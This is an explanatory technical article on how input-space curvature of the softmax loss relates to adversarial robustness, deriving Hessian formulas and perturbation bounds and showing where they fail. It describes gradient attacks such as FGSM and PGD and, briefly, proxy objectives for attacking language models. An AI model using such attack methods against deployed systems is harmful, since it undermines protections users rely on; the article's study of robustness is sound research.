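# Gaussian smoothing, the Hessian of the softmax loss and adversarial robustness: when input-space curvature predicts robustness, and where the prediction fails for large models

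## What is being measured, and what it is supposed to predict

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep its prediction when someone makes small changes to the input in order to alter that prediction. Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a correct label into a wrong one. One explanation involves the shape of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Near a given input, the loss can be flat, slope, or curve upwards. Theory developed since the late 2010s links low curvature to high robustness. Curvature is an attractive measurement because it can be estimated without an attack, for instance by adding Gaussian noise to the input and recording how the loss changes. But such an estimate predicts robustness to adversarial changes only under certain conditions, several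 of which are hard to meet for large language models.

### From scores to a loss

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. The network first computes a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the classes cat, dog and fox have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, here cat. The softmax loss, also known as cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox.

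Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) calls this property translation invariance.

The loss does not always determine whether the prediction is correct, though. With two classes, the prediction becomes wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). With three, a prediction with a loss between ln 2 and ln 3 (about 1.10) can be right or wrong, and only a loss above ln 3 guarantees an error. For example, if the correct class is cat and its logit is listed first, logits of 1.5, 1.6 and 0 give a wrong prediction at a loss of 0.85, while logits of 0.1, 0 and 0 give a correct one at a loss of 1.03.

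### Slope and bend

Training treats the loss as a function of the weights, but to study robustness we hold the weights fixed and vary the input. Suppose a two-class problem has a single number as its input, and at the starting point the loss is 0.20 and its slope is 1. If the loss is a straight line, the input has to move by 0.49 before the loss reaches 0.69 and the prediction flips. If the slope instead grows at a rate of 10 per unit as the input moves, a move of 0.23 is enough, and at a rate of 100, a move of 0.09 is enough. This rate is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with several curves that have the same height and slope at the starting point but bend by different amounts.

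Real inputs contain many more numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The slope becomes the input gradient, a vector of 3,072 first derivatives that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The curvature becomes the input Hessian, a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of about 9.4 million second derivatives. The next section gives its formula for the softmax loss.

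The Hessian is usually summarized by its eigenvalues. A step along an eigenvector changes the gradient only along that same direction, and the eigenvalue is the rate of change. Each eigenvalue is thus the one-dimensional curvature from the picture above, taken along the line through the image in the eigenvector's direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpest upward bend in any direction. The sum of the eigenvalues, divided by 3,072, is the average bend over random directions. The sum of their squares counts upward and downward bends alike.

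Summaries of curvature, such as the largest and the average eigenvalue of the Hessian, can differ greatly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a ResNet-18, a common image network, averaged them over 100 test images and found that only a few were large. In an extreme case of that pattern, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 3,071 zeros, the largest is 100 and the average is about 0.03, so a claim of "low curvature" is ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

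Input-space curvature also depends on units. Storing the same images with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the Hessian's eigenvalues 65,025 times smaller.

### Curvature in the weights is a different quantity

Most writing on "flat minima" concerns a different Hessian, which holds second derivatives with respect to the weights. A minimum is flat in this sense if the loss barely changes when the weights change slightly, and the usual hope is that such a model does better on new data. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* is a training method that seeks such minima by perturbing the weights at every step. Flatness in the weights and flatness in the input share mathematical tools, but *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022) says they build on "orthogonal axes" and advises always checking which one an author means. The title of a paper may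 not make this clear. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measured flatness in the weights, using the loss on adversarially altered images, and found that flatter minima went with robustness that carried over better to new images.

Curvature in the weights is related to curvature in the input. In a linear layer the weights multiply the input, so enlarging the input by one per cent has the same effect as enlarging the weights by one per cent. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the last layer of deep networks and uses that layer's weight curvature to derive a radius within which the loss should stay below a chosen tolerance.

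The radius is not valid because its derivation leaves out the slope of the loss, as Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*. The derivation treats the slope as zero because training has reached a minimum, but a minimum of the average loss need not be a minimum for any single example. Opazo's counterexample has three training points, all at input 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds, and the three examples' slopes average to zero although none of them is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times the limit given by the curvature formula. Opazo found the same failure in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images. Shifting the last-layer features by a thousandth of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest increased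 the loss by more than the curvature term for every pair of network and image.

Weight curvature has a second defect as a predictor. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weights shifts all logits equally, and softmax cancels the shift, so the classifier is unchanged. But Opazo proved that the tractable stand-in for weight curvature used by Walter and colleagues grows without limit under such shifts. Input-space curvature avoids this problem because it depends only on the function from input to loss. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) makes the same argument for a related quantity, the rate at which successive input derivatives grow. In Poschl's small experiments, this rate was between 1.5 and 2 for well-performing models on a two-dimensional toy problem and about −3 on handwritten digits, so what counts as low depends on the task even for an input-space measure.

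Weight flatness is only loosely correlated with robustness to input changes. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) notes that weight sharpness gives an upper bound on input sensitivity, but the bound also depends on the size of the weights, which varies so much that the correlation can be positive or negative. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) found that perturbing weights alone can improve adversarial robustness. Weight flatness is therefore a reason to investigate a model's robustness further, but a poor substitute for measuring input-space curvature.

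### Perturbations, attacks and certificates

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with either the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. If an attacker shifts every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 4 brightness levels out of 255, the ℓ∞ size is 4/255, or 0.016. The ℓ2 size is 0.87 because it combines the changes to all 3,072 values.

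A classifier is robust at an input, for a given radius, if every input within that distance gets the same prediction. An adversarial example is an input within the radius that gets a different prediction. Walter and colleagues also define robustness in terms of the loss, where a model is robust if no perturbation within the radius raises the loss by more than a tolerance. Curvature relates directly to this second definition, and relates to predictions only through the loss.

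An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the input gradient once and takes a single step, moving every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the result back within the permitted radius if it falls outside. Other attacks need no gradients. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes those that use the model's confidence scores from those that use only the final label, and notes that recent attacks of these kinds often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

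Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. The figure can't be interpreted without knowing the attack. For an ordinary ResNet-18 at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured 38.0% under FGSM, 0.5% under PGD with 7 steps and 0.2% with 20. The network was the same in each test, but FGSM missed many of the failures that PGD found. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a formalism on this distinction between whether a failure exists and whether a given procedure finds it. A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but because attacks can miss failures, an unsuccessful one says very little about robustness. Proving robustness requires a certificate, such as the kind Gaussian smoothing provides, which mathematically guarantees that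 no perturbation within some radius changes the prediction.

Adversarial training, the best-known defence, runs an attack during training and teaches the network to label the altered inputs correctly, which usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. After a few extra rounds of adversarial training, the same ResNet-18 scored 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD. The gap between the weak and strong attacks had nearly closed, and the input Hessian's eigenvalues had fallen sharply. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues connect these two changes by noting that where the loss is nearly linear, one gradient computation gives the right attack direction and further steps add little.

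The claim that upward curvature reduces robustness is compatible with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which blamed adversarial examples on networks being "too linear". In a linear model, the effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes add up, so a steep gradient makes the model vulnerable even without curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hold the gradient fixed and ask what curvature adds, and upward curvature makes the model more vulnerable. Curvature therefore cannot predict robustness without the gradient and the starting loss.

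### Random noise is a weak adversary

A model can classify an image correctly under heavy random noise and still misclassify it after a tiny deliberate change. If the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, is flat, the smallest change that alters the label moves the image straight towards it. A random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along that path, so random noise must be roughly √d times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves this for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones whose boundary bends little. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives the same scaling for Gaussian noise and confirms the predictions on image networks.

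For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55. If the boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise must typically reach a length of about 28 to cross it, which is half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. Fawzi and colleagues also analysed intermediate cases, in which an attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace. If the subspace has one per cent of the input dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum.

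Noise stability, an unchanged prediction under random perturbations, is a much weaker property than adversarial robustness, but papers often use "robust" for both. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, prove that lower input-space curvature gives more stable features under Gaussian noise. Their result covers typical perturbations but does not establish stability under the worst-case perturbation.

### From an estimate to a conclusion

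Suppose, then, that an engineer has a trained model and an estimate of its input-space curvature, and wants to know how large a perturbation the model can withstand in the worst case. The standard argument replaces the loss L near an input x by a quadratic:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here r is the perturbation, g is the input gradient and H is the input Hessian. We then look for the shortest r that raises the right-hand side to the level where the prediction flips. Inferring the model's actual behaviour from this estimate depends on three assumptions.

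The quadratic approximation has to hold at the perturbation size that matters. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explicitly require r to be "sufficiently small", but an attacker's allowance depends on what people fail to notice, not on where the approximation breaks down. Many networks are built from linear pieces, so their logits have no curvature at almost any single point, although they bend over longer distances. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how the gradient changes over a finite step. Walter and colleagues produced a more extreme example by multiplying a network's last-layer weights by 50. In their notation this multiplies every logit by 50, so the ranking of the classes and the adversarial examples don't change. But the loss became almost flat along the path of an attack before rising sharply, so a curvature reading at the start of the path would have suggested strong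 robustness.

The estimate also has to capture the worst direction. Methods that use little compute probe random directions, and the example with a single eigenvalue of 100 shows that an average over these can hide the direction that matters. There is evidence that attackers find atypical directions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces along straight lines through the input and found significantly more in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

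Finally, the loss has to track the failure one cares about. For an image classifier with a known correct label it does so fairly well, although a loss between ln 2 and the logarithm of the number of classes doesn't settle whether the prediction is correct. The loss can also be flat where the prediction is wrong. When Walter and colleagues followed PGD attacks step by step, their curvature measure peaked around the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing, because the network had become confident in the wrong class. Language models pose a deeper difficulty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that safety properties such as "produces nothing harmful" have no formal loss function, and that attackers are not confined to a small radius around a prompt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*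 (2025) points out that text is also discrete, which makes gradient-based attacks less effective. Researchers have settled for proxies, such as the probability that a reply opens with an agreeable phrase. One can compute the curvature of that proxy, but a reply that opens agreeably may still contain nothing harmful.

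## The Hessian of the softmax loss, term by term

The quadratic approximation uses the input gradient g and the input Hessian H, which both have exact formulas for the softmax loss. The formula for H splits the curvature into a part from the softmax and a part from the logits. The two parts depend differently on the model's confidence and architecture.

Let z₁ to z_C be the logits for C classes, p the vector of softmax probabilities, and y a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The Jacobian J has one row per class, and row k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the input, so for a CIFAR-10 classifier it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The loss is

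L = ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) − z_correct

Differentiating the logarithm with respect to logit k gives pₖ, and the last part subtracts 1 if k is the correct class. The derivative is therefore pₖ − yₖ, and the chain rule gives the input gradient:

g = Jᵀ(p − y) = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇zₖ

In the earlier example with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for cat, dog and fox, and cat as the correct label, p − y is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The loss rises when the cat logit falls or either of the other two rises, and a small change in the dog logit affects the loss almost three times as much as the same change in the fox logit.

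Each summand in g is a product of two quantities that depend on the input, so the second differentiation uses the product rule. The derivative of pₖ with respect to its own logit is pₖ(1 − pₖ), and with respect to another logit j it is −pₖpⱼ. Together these entries form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. The derivative of ∇zₖ is the logit's own Hessian, ∇²zₖ. The result is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²zₖ

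We call the two parts the softmax term and the logit term. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures*, use the more general names "Gauss–Newton component" and "tensor component", and credit the underlying calculus to work going back to 1992. The correct label y appears only in the logit term, so if that term is zero, the curvature at an input is the same whether the model's prediction is right or wrong.

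### The softmax term is a variance

Suppose the input moves in a direction v. The vector a = Jv then lists how fast each logit changes, and the softmax term's curvature along v is

Σₖ pₖaₖ² − (Σₖ pₖaₖ)²

This is the variance of the logits' rates of change, with each class weighted by its probability. It measures how much a step changes the differences between the logits of the likely classes. If a step lowers the cat logit at rate 1, raises the dog logit at rate 1 and leaves the fox logit unchanged, the variance is 0.73. If all three logits rise at the same rate, the variance is zero.

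A variance cannot be negative, so the softmax term is positive semidefinite. It can add upward curvature to the loss or no curvature, but never downward curvature. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, prove the same result from the entries of diag(p) − ppᵀ, where each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

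The variance also determines the term's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which it has curvature. Because the softmax makes every probability positive, the variance is zero only when all logits change at the same rate. This rules out one direction in logit space and leaves C − 1, and multiplying by J on both sides cannot increase the rank. For a ten-class model, the softmax term therefore has curvature in at most nine independent directions and is exactly zero in at least 3,063 of the 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. This fits the handful of large eigenvalues that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured in a ResNet-18. The bound is looser for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and looser still for a language model, which has one logit for each of its tens of thousands of tokens or more.

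The size of the softmax term depends on the probabilities and on the Jacobian J. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) show in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* that no eigenvalue of diag(p) − ppᵀ exceeds ½, and that the largest eigenvalue equals ½ when two classes share all the probability equally. For cat, dog and fox, the largest eigenvalue is 0.37. It falls towards zero as the model becomes certain of one class, but it is also small when the model is undecided among many classes. With 1,000 equally likely classes, it is 0.001. The Jacobian is not bounded in this way, so a very large softmax term always means that the logits are very sensitive to the input.

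### Two classes, with numbers

With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the logits. Let m be the correct class's logit minus the other class's, p the probability of the correct class, and w the gradient of m with respect to the input. The softmax term becomes p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which has a single non-zero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖². The table assumes that m is a linear function of the input and that w has length 10.

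| Probability of the correct class | Loss | Length of the gradient | Largest eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 9 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 on the decision boundary and falls off equally on both sides. As an attacker moves from a confident correct prediction to the boundary, curvature increases, by a factor of 25 in the table, even though the logits are linear throughout. The first and last rows have the same eigenvalue, although one is a confident correct answer and the other a confident mistake. The factor also makes a saturated model look flat whether or not it is robust.

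### Closed forms for ReLU networks

A ReLU network uses an activation function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. Within each linear piece the logits have no curvature, so the logit term is zero and H equals the softmax term. Singla and colleagues derived this closed form for deep ReLU networks and used it to compute the eigenvalues of H without building the matrix. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Writing diag(p) − ppᵀ as LLᵀ and setting B = JᵀL gives H = BBᵀ. The matrix BᵀB has the same non-zero eigenvalues but is only 1,000 × 1,000. The decomposition took about 4.2 seconds for a ResNet-50 on one consumer graphics card. The method needs the gradient of every logit, so it requires more computation as the number of classes grows.

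The closed form also relates curvature to the gradient. In the two-class case the gradient is g = −(1 − p)w, so H equals p/(1 − p) times ggᵀ. The loss therefore curves only along the gradient direction, and p and g are enough to compute the curvature.

Singla and colleagues prove an approximate version for many classes. They assume that the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1 and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. As the number of classes C grows, the Hessian then approaches ggᵀ/(1 − p), which again has one curved direction, parallel to the gradient. In their derivation, the part of diag(p) − ppᵀ that the approximation drops is √(C − 2)/C times as large as the part it keeps, where size is the root of the summed squared entries. This ratio is 3% for 1,000 classes and 28% for ten.

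They tested this consequence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. For each photograph they computed which pixels mattered most to the loss, once from the gradient alone and once with the Hessian included. The two maps were nearly the same when the network was confident and differed when it was not. They saw the same trend in an SE-ResNet-50, which is not piecewise linear because it contains sigmoid functions. They rescaled both maps to the same length before comparing them, so the result supports the claim about direction but doesn't show how large the curvature was. It suggests that the Hessian of a ReLU classifier adds little to the gradient's information about the direction of an adversarial attack when the classifier is confident, and more when it is uncertain.

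### The logit term and the kinks of ReLU networks

The logit term adds up the curvatures of the logits, each weighted by the model's error on that class. With two classes it simplifies to −(1 − p)∇²m, so it bends the loss upwards where the correct class's lead m bends downwards. Unlike the softmax term, it can have negative eigenvalues, and the number of classes does not limit its rank.

Suppose that in the table above, m also bends downwards along w at a rate of 50. At p = 0.90 the logit term adds 5 to the softmax term's 9. At p = 0.99 it adds 0.5 to 0.99, so growing confidence in the right answer shrinks both terms by about the same factor. But at p = 0.01 the logit term is 49.5, while the softmax term is again 0.99. So if the logits are curved, the loss need not be flat around a confident mistake. Walter and colleagues found it almost flat there, but their measure omits the logit term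 and depends on the probabilities only through the factors pₖ(1 − pₖ).

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) leaves out the softmax and bounds the smallest adversarial perturbation using the Hessian of the logit margin m instead of the Hessian of the loss. High confidence does not shrink the Hessian of m as it does that of the loss, and any curvature the logits share cancels out. However, the theorem requires logits with continuous second derivatives, which excludes ReLU networks.

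In a ReLU network, m bends only where two linear pieces meet and its gradient jumps. In the table row with p = 0.90, m is 2.2 and falls at a rate of 10, so the boundary is 0.22 away. If the network has a kink at a distance of 0.05, after which m falls at a rate of 30, the boundary is only 0.11 away. The Hessian at the starting point is the same with or without the kink. At the kink, no ordinary second derivative exists, and Bolshim and Kugaevskikh point out that the zero software returns there is a convention.

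The logit term is only guaranteed to vanish if every operation in the network is locally linear, up to a constant. Walter and colleagues correct the common assumption that ReLU activations alone are enough. Convolutions and max-pooling are locally linear, as is batch normalisation in a trained network, because it rescales by stored averages. Multiplying two activations together, or normalising a vector by its own current size, is not. For networks built from linear, convolutional and batch-normalisation layers with ReLU, Walter and colleagues show by working backwards layer by layer that all the curvature comes from the output.

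### Smooth activations and normalisation

A small network shows how a smooth activation function σ enters the logit term. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, consider two layers and a single output, f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), whose Hessian is

∇²f = W₁ᵀ diag(σ''(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each hidden unit adds curvature along its own row of W₁, equal to the product of σ'' at its current input, its output weight and the squared length of that row. A unit with σ'' = 0.5, an output weight of −2 and a row of length 3 contributes 0.5 × (−2) × 3² = −9.

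The second derivative of the activation function peaks at 2 for LiSHT, about 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, all at an input of zero. Among adversarially trained ResNet-18s, those whose activations had higher peaks also had larger top eigenvalues of the input Hessian, a difference that also matters for how well such training generalizes. The paper presents the formula as intuition and does not prove that a higher peak always means more curvature. There are exceptions because terms with output weights of opposite sign can cancel, and the second derivative is small for units whose inputs are far from zero.

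ReLU is a limiting case of SiLU, x · sigmoid(x), because x · sigmoid(βx) approaches ReLU as β grows. The peak curvature of x · sigmoid(βx) is β/2, but the region where it bends narrows in proportion to 1/β. At β = 100 the peak is 50, in a band a few hundredths wide, so a Hessian computed at a random point will usually miss it. The same study therefore rates a non-smooth activation by the difference between its slopes on either side of the kink.

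Normalisation layers in transformers also add curvature. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives the second derivative of RMSNorm and bounds it by 6γ/(s²√d), where γ is the largest learned scale, d is the length of the vector and s is essentially its root mean square. Halving the activations therefore quadruples the bound, so the layer's curvature can be largest where its input is small.

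Khemais then bounds the curvature of RMSNorm followed by the feed-forward layer of a transformer block, using only the trained weights and the size of the activations. None of the 1,200 samples from five small transformers exceeded the bound, but the bound was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found. The bound for RMSNorm alone was only 13 to 16 times too large, so most of the slack comes from multiplying the bounds of successive operations. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the samples used random directions, which can miss the direction of greatest curvature.

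### Attention

An attention layer combines information across tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. It computes a score for every pair of tokens from the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector. A softmax turns each token's scores into weights, and the output for that token is the weighted average of the value vectors. The layer is curved because the scores multiply inputs by inputs and because the softmax is nonlinear. The softmax contributes the matrix diag(P) − PPᵀ to the layer's Jacobian, where P now holds attention weights instead of class probabilities.

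Most theoretical work on the smoothness of attention concerns its Lipschitz constant, the smallest K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no such constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and one token is 0. That token's scores are all 0, so its weights are equal and its output is the average of the tokens. If it moves slightly, the weights shift towards the tokens on one side, and the output changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the tokens. With all layer weights equal to 1, the rate is 67 for tokens 0, −10 and 10, and 6,667 for tokens 0, −100 and 100. It grows without limit as the tokens spread further apart.

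This result is about slope, so it applies most directly to J in the softmax term. It also implies curvature, since a function's slope can vary only if the function bends. Kim and colleagues propose a variant that scores tokens by their distance instead of their dot product and has a Lipschitz constant, provided that queries and keys share weights. Dot-product attention remains the standard, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes it as locally but not globally Lipschitz.

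The lack of a global constant is less of a problem in practice, because normalisation keeps the tokens entering an attention layer within some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) show in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that within this radius the Lipschitz constant grows at most like √n, where n is the number of tokens, and that some inputs reach this rate at realistic lengths. They also measured the local constant on text from *Alice in Wonderland*, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. In BERT it grew roughly like the fourth root of n, so quadrupling the length raised it by about 40%. In the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors, which raises R. Longer prompts therefore tend to make an attention layer more sensitive, by an amount that depends on the model.

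Later bounds also depend on how attention is distributed across tokens. In Yudin and colleagues' bound, the softmax contributes little when each token attends almost entirely to one other token, or evenly to very many. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was tighter than earlier ones in every layer and head of a large vision transformer.

Khemais finds that changing a single earlier token affects an attention head's output in proportion to the attention weight that token receives. The resulting bound held at all 12 places tested in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It was 12 to 111 times the measured effect when computed from the actual activations, and a median of 170,000 times when computed from the weights alone. These figures are for one layer, and bounding a whole model this way would multiply such factors across dozens of layers. They also cover only the first derivative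 of attention. The formula for the logit term is as exact for a transformer as for any other network, but these bounds are too loose to give a useful estimate of the term's size.

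## Predicting the smallest adversarial perturbation from gradient and curvature

The quadratic approximation uses the gradient g and the Hessian H to predict how far an input must move before the classifier's prediction changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a lower bound on this distance that depends only on the length of g, the largest eigenvalue ν of H, and c, which is how much the loss must rise before the prediction flips. Their theorem covers two classes, where the prediction flips at a loss of ln 2. Since the loss is never negative, c is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

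Let r* be the shortest perturbation, in the ℓ2 norm, that raises the quadratic approximation by c. If ν is positive, then

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

The proof limits how much a perturbation of length α can raise the loss. The slope adds at most ‖g‖α, when the perturbation points along the gradient. The curvature adds at most ½να², when the perturbation points along u, the eigenvector that belongs to ν. The loss therefore cannot rise by c unless ‖g‖α + ½να² is at least c. This sum grows with α, so setting it equal to c and solving for α gives the bound.

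For an upper bound, move the input along u, in whichever of its two directions the loss slopes upwards. The quadratic approximation then rises by exactly |gᵀu|α + ½να², which reaches c at

α = (|gᵀu|/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The shortest perturbation cannot be longer than this one. The two formulas differ only in the slope they use, so they agree when the gradient g is parallel to u. The steepest direction is then also the most sharply curved, and an attacker benefits from both. We call the ratio |gᵀu|/‖g‖ the alignment, which is 1 when g and u are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

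The table uses a gradient of length 1 and c = 0.5.

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound | Upper bound, alignment 0.90 | Upper bound, alignment 0.43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Upper bounds above 0.50 matter only if the loss curves downwards along the gradient, because otherwise a step of 0.50 along the gradient is always enough.

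### Which quantity sets the radius

The ratio 2νc/‖g‖² determines how much slope and curvature each affect the lower bound. When the ratio is small, the bound is close to c/‖g‖, the radius at zero curvature. When it is large, the bound is close to √(2c/ν), which doesn't depend on the gradient. The two approximations are equal at ν = 2‖g‖²/c, which is 4 for the values in the table.

Whether reducing the gradient or the curvature would help a network more depends on the curvature ν. At ν = 0.1, halving the gradient raises the lower bound from 0.49 to 0.92, while removing the curvature raises it only to 0.50. At ν = 100, halving the gradient raises the bound only from 0.090 to 0.095, while cutting the curvature to a quarter raises it to 0.16.

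With C > 2 classes, the lower bound on r* still holds with a threshold of ln 2, but the upper bound needs a threshold of ln C. For ten classes, the thresholds are 0.69 and 2.30, which pushes the bounds further apart.

The theorem also gives a bound for ℓ∞ attacks, though a much smaller one. A perturbation that changes each of d values by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d, so dividing the ℓ2 bound by √d gives a bound for ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels out of 255.

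### Alignment and curvature in trained networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and the direction of highest curvature on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have an alignment of about 0.02, so both values are far above chance. They conclude that the bounds are approximately tight in practice.

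The table supports this, although alignment makes much difference only when curvature is low. At ν = 100, the upper bound cannot exceed 0.10 even if the gradient is perpendicular to u. The fine-tuned networks, which have low curvature, are also the ones with an alignment of 0.90.

The softmax accounts for some of this alignment. In a two-class ReLU network the Hessian is a multiple of ggᵀ, so the alignment is exactly 1 wherever the Hessian exists and is not zero. A lemma in *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, implies that a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient's direction nearly unchanged if the gradient is close to an eigenvector of H, and turns it otherwise. Comparing the gradients before and after such a step therefore tests for alignment and takes little computation. But the test doesn't identify which eigenvector the gradient is close to, and a gradient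 along a direction of little curvature also passes.

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the eigenvalues on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as it had on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared curvature profiles, which plot all the eigenvalues in order of size, before and after fine-tuning. They generated the adversarial examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and fine-tuned for 20 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Fine-tuning also flattened cross-sections of the decision boundaries and moved the boundaries away from the images. The researchers started from already trained networks, which helped separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other changes during training.

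*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) similarly reports that robust training lowered a normalised measure of curvature by more than three orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training.

The theorem predicts that robustness rises as curvature falls if g and c stay the same. But fine-tuning can change g and c as well as curvature, so the profiles alone do not establish that lower curvature made the networks robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues have better evidence from CURE, a training penalty on curvature that raised robustness without any adversarial examples.

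### Why the lower bound is not a guarantee

The lower bound applies to r*, the solution of the quadratic approximation, but a real network may not follow that approximation. The earlier two-class example, in which the logits are linear and their difference has a gradient of length 10, shows how large the error can be. In that example, the gradient of the loss is parallel to u, so the two bounds coincide and give a single predicted radius.

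The predicted radius is supposed to be a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but here it exceeds that distance, so an attacker could succeed with a perturbation smaller than the bound. The gap grows with the model's confidence. When the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.90, the predicted radius is 0.27 and the true distance is 0.22. At a probability of 0.99, they are 1.08 and 0.46, and at 0.999, they are 3.62 and 0.69.

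The error arises because the largest eigenvalue grows 25-fold between a probability of 0.99 and the boundary. When the model is very confident, the loss saturates, meaning that its derivatives approach zero. This shrinks both g and ν, so the most confident predictions get the most inflated radii. Walter and colleagues exploited the same weakness by multiplying all logits by 50.

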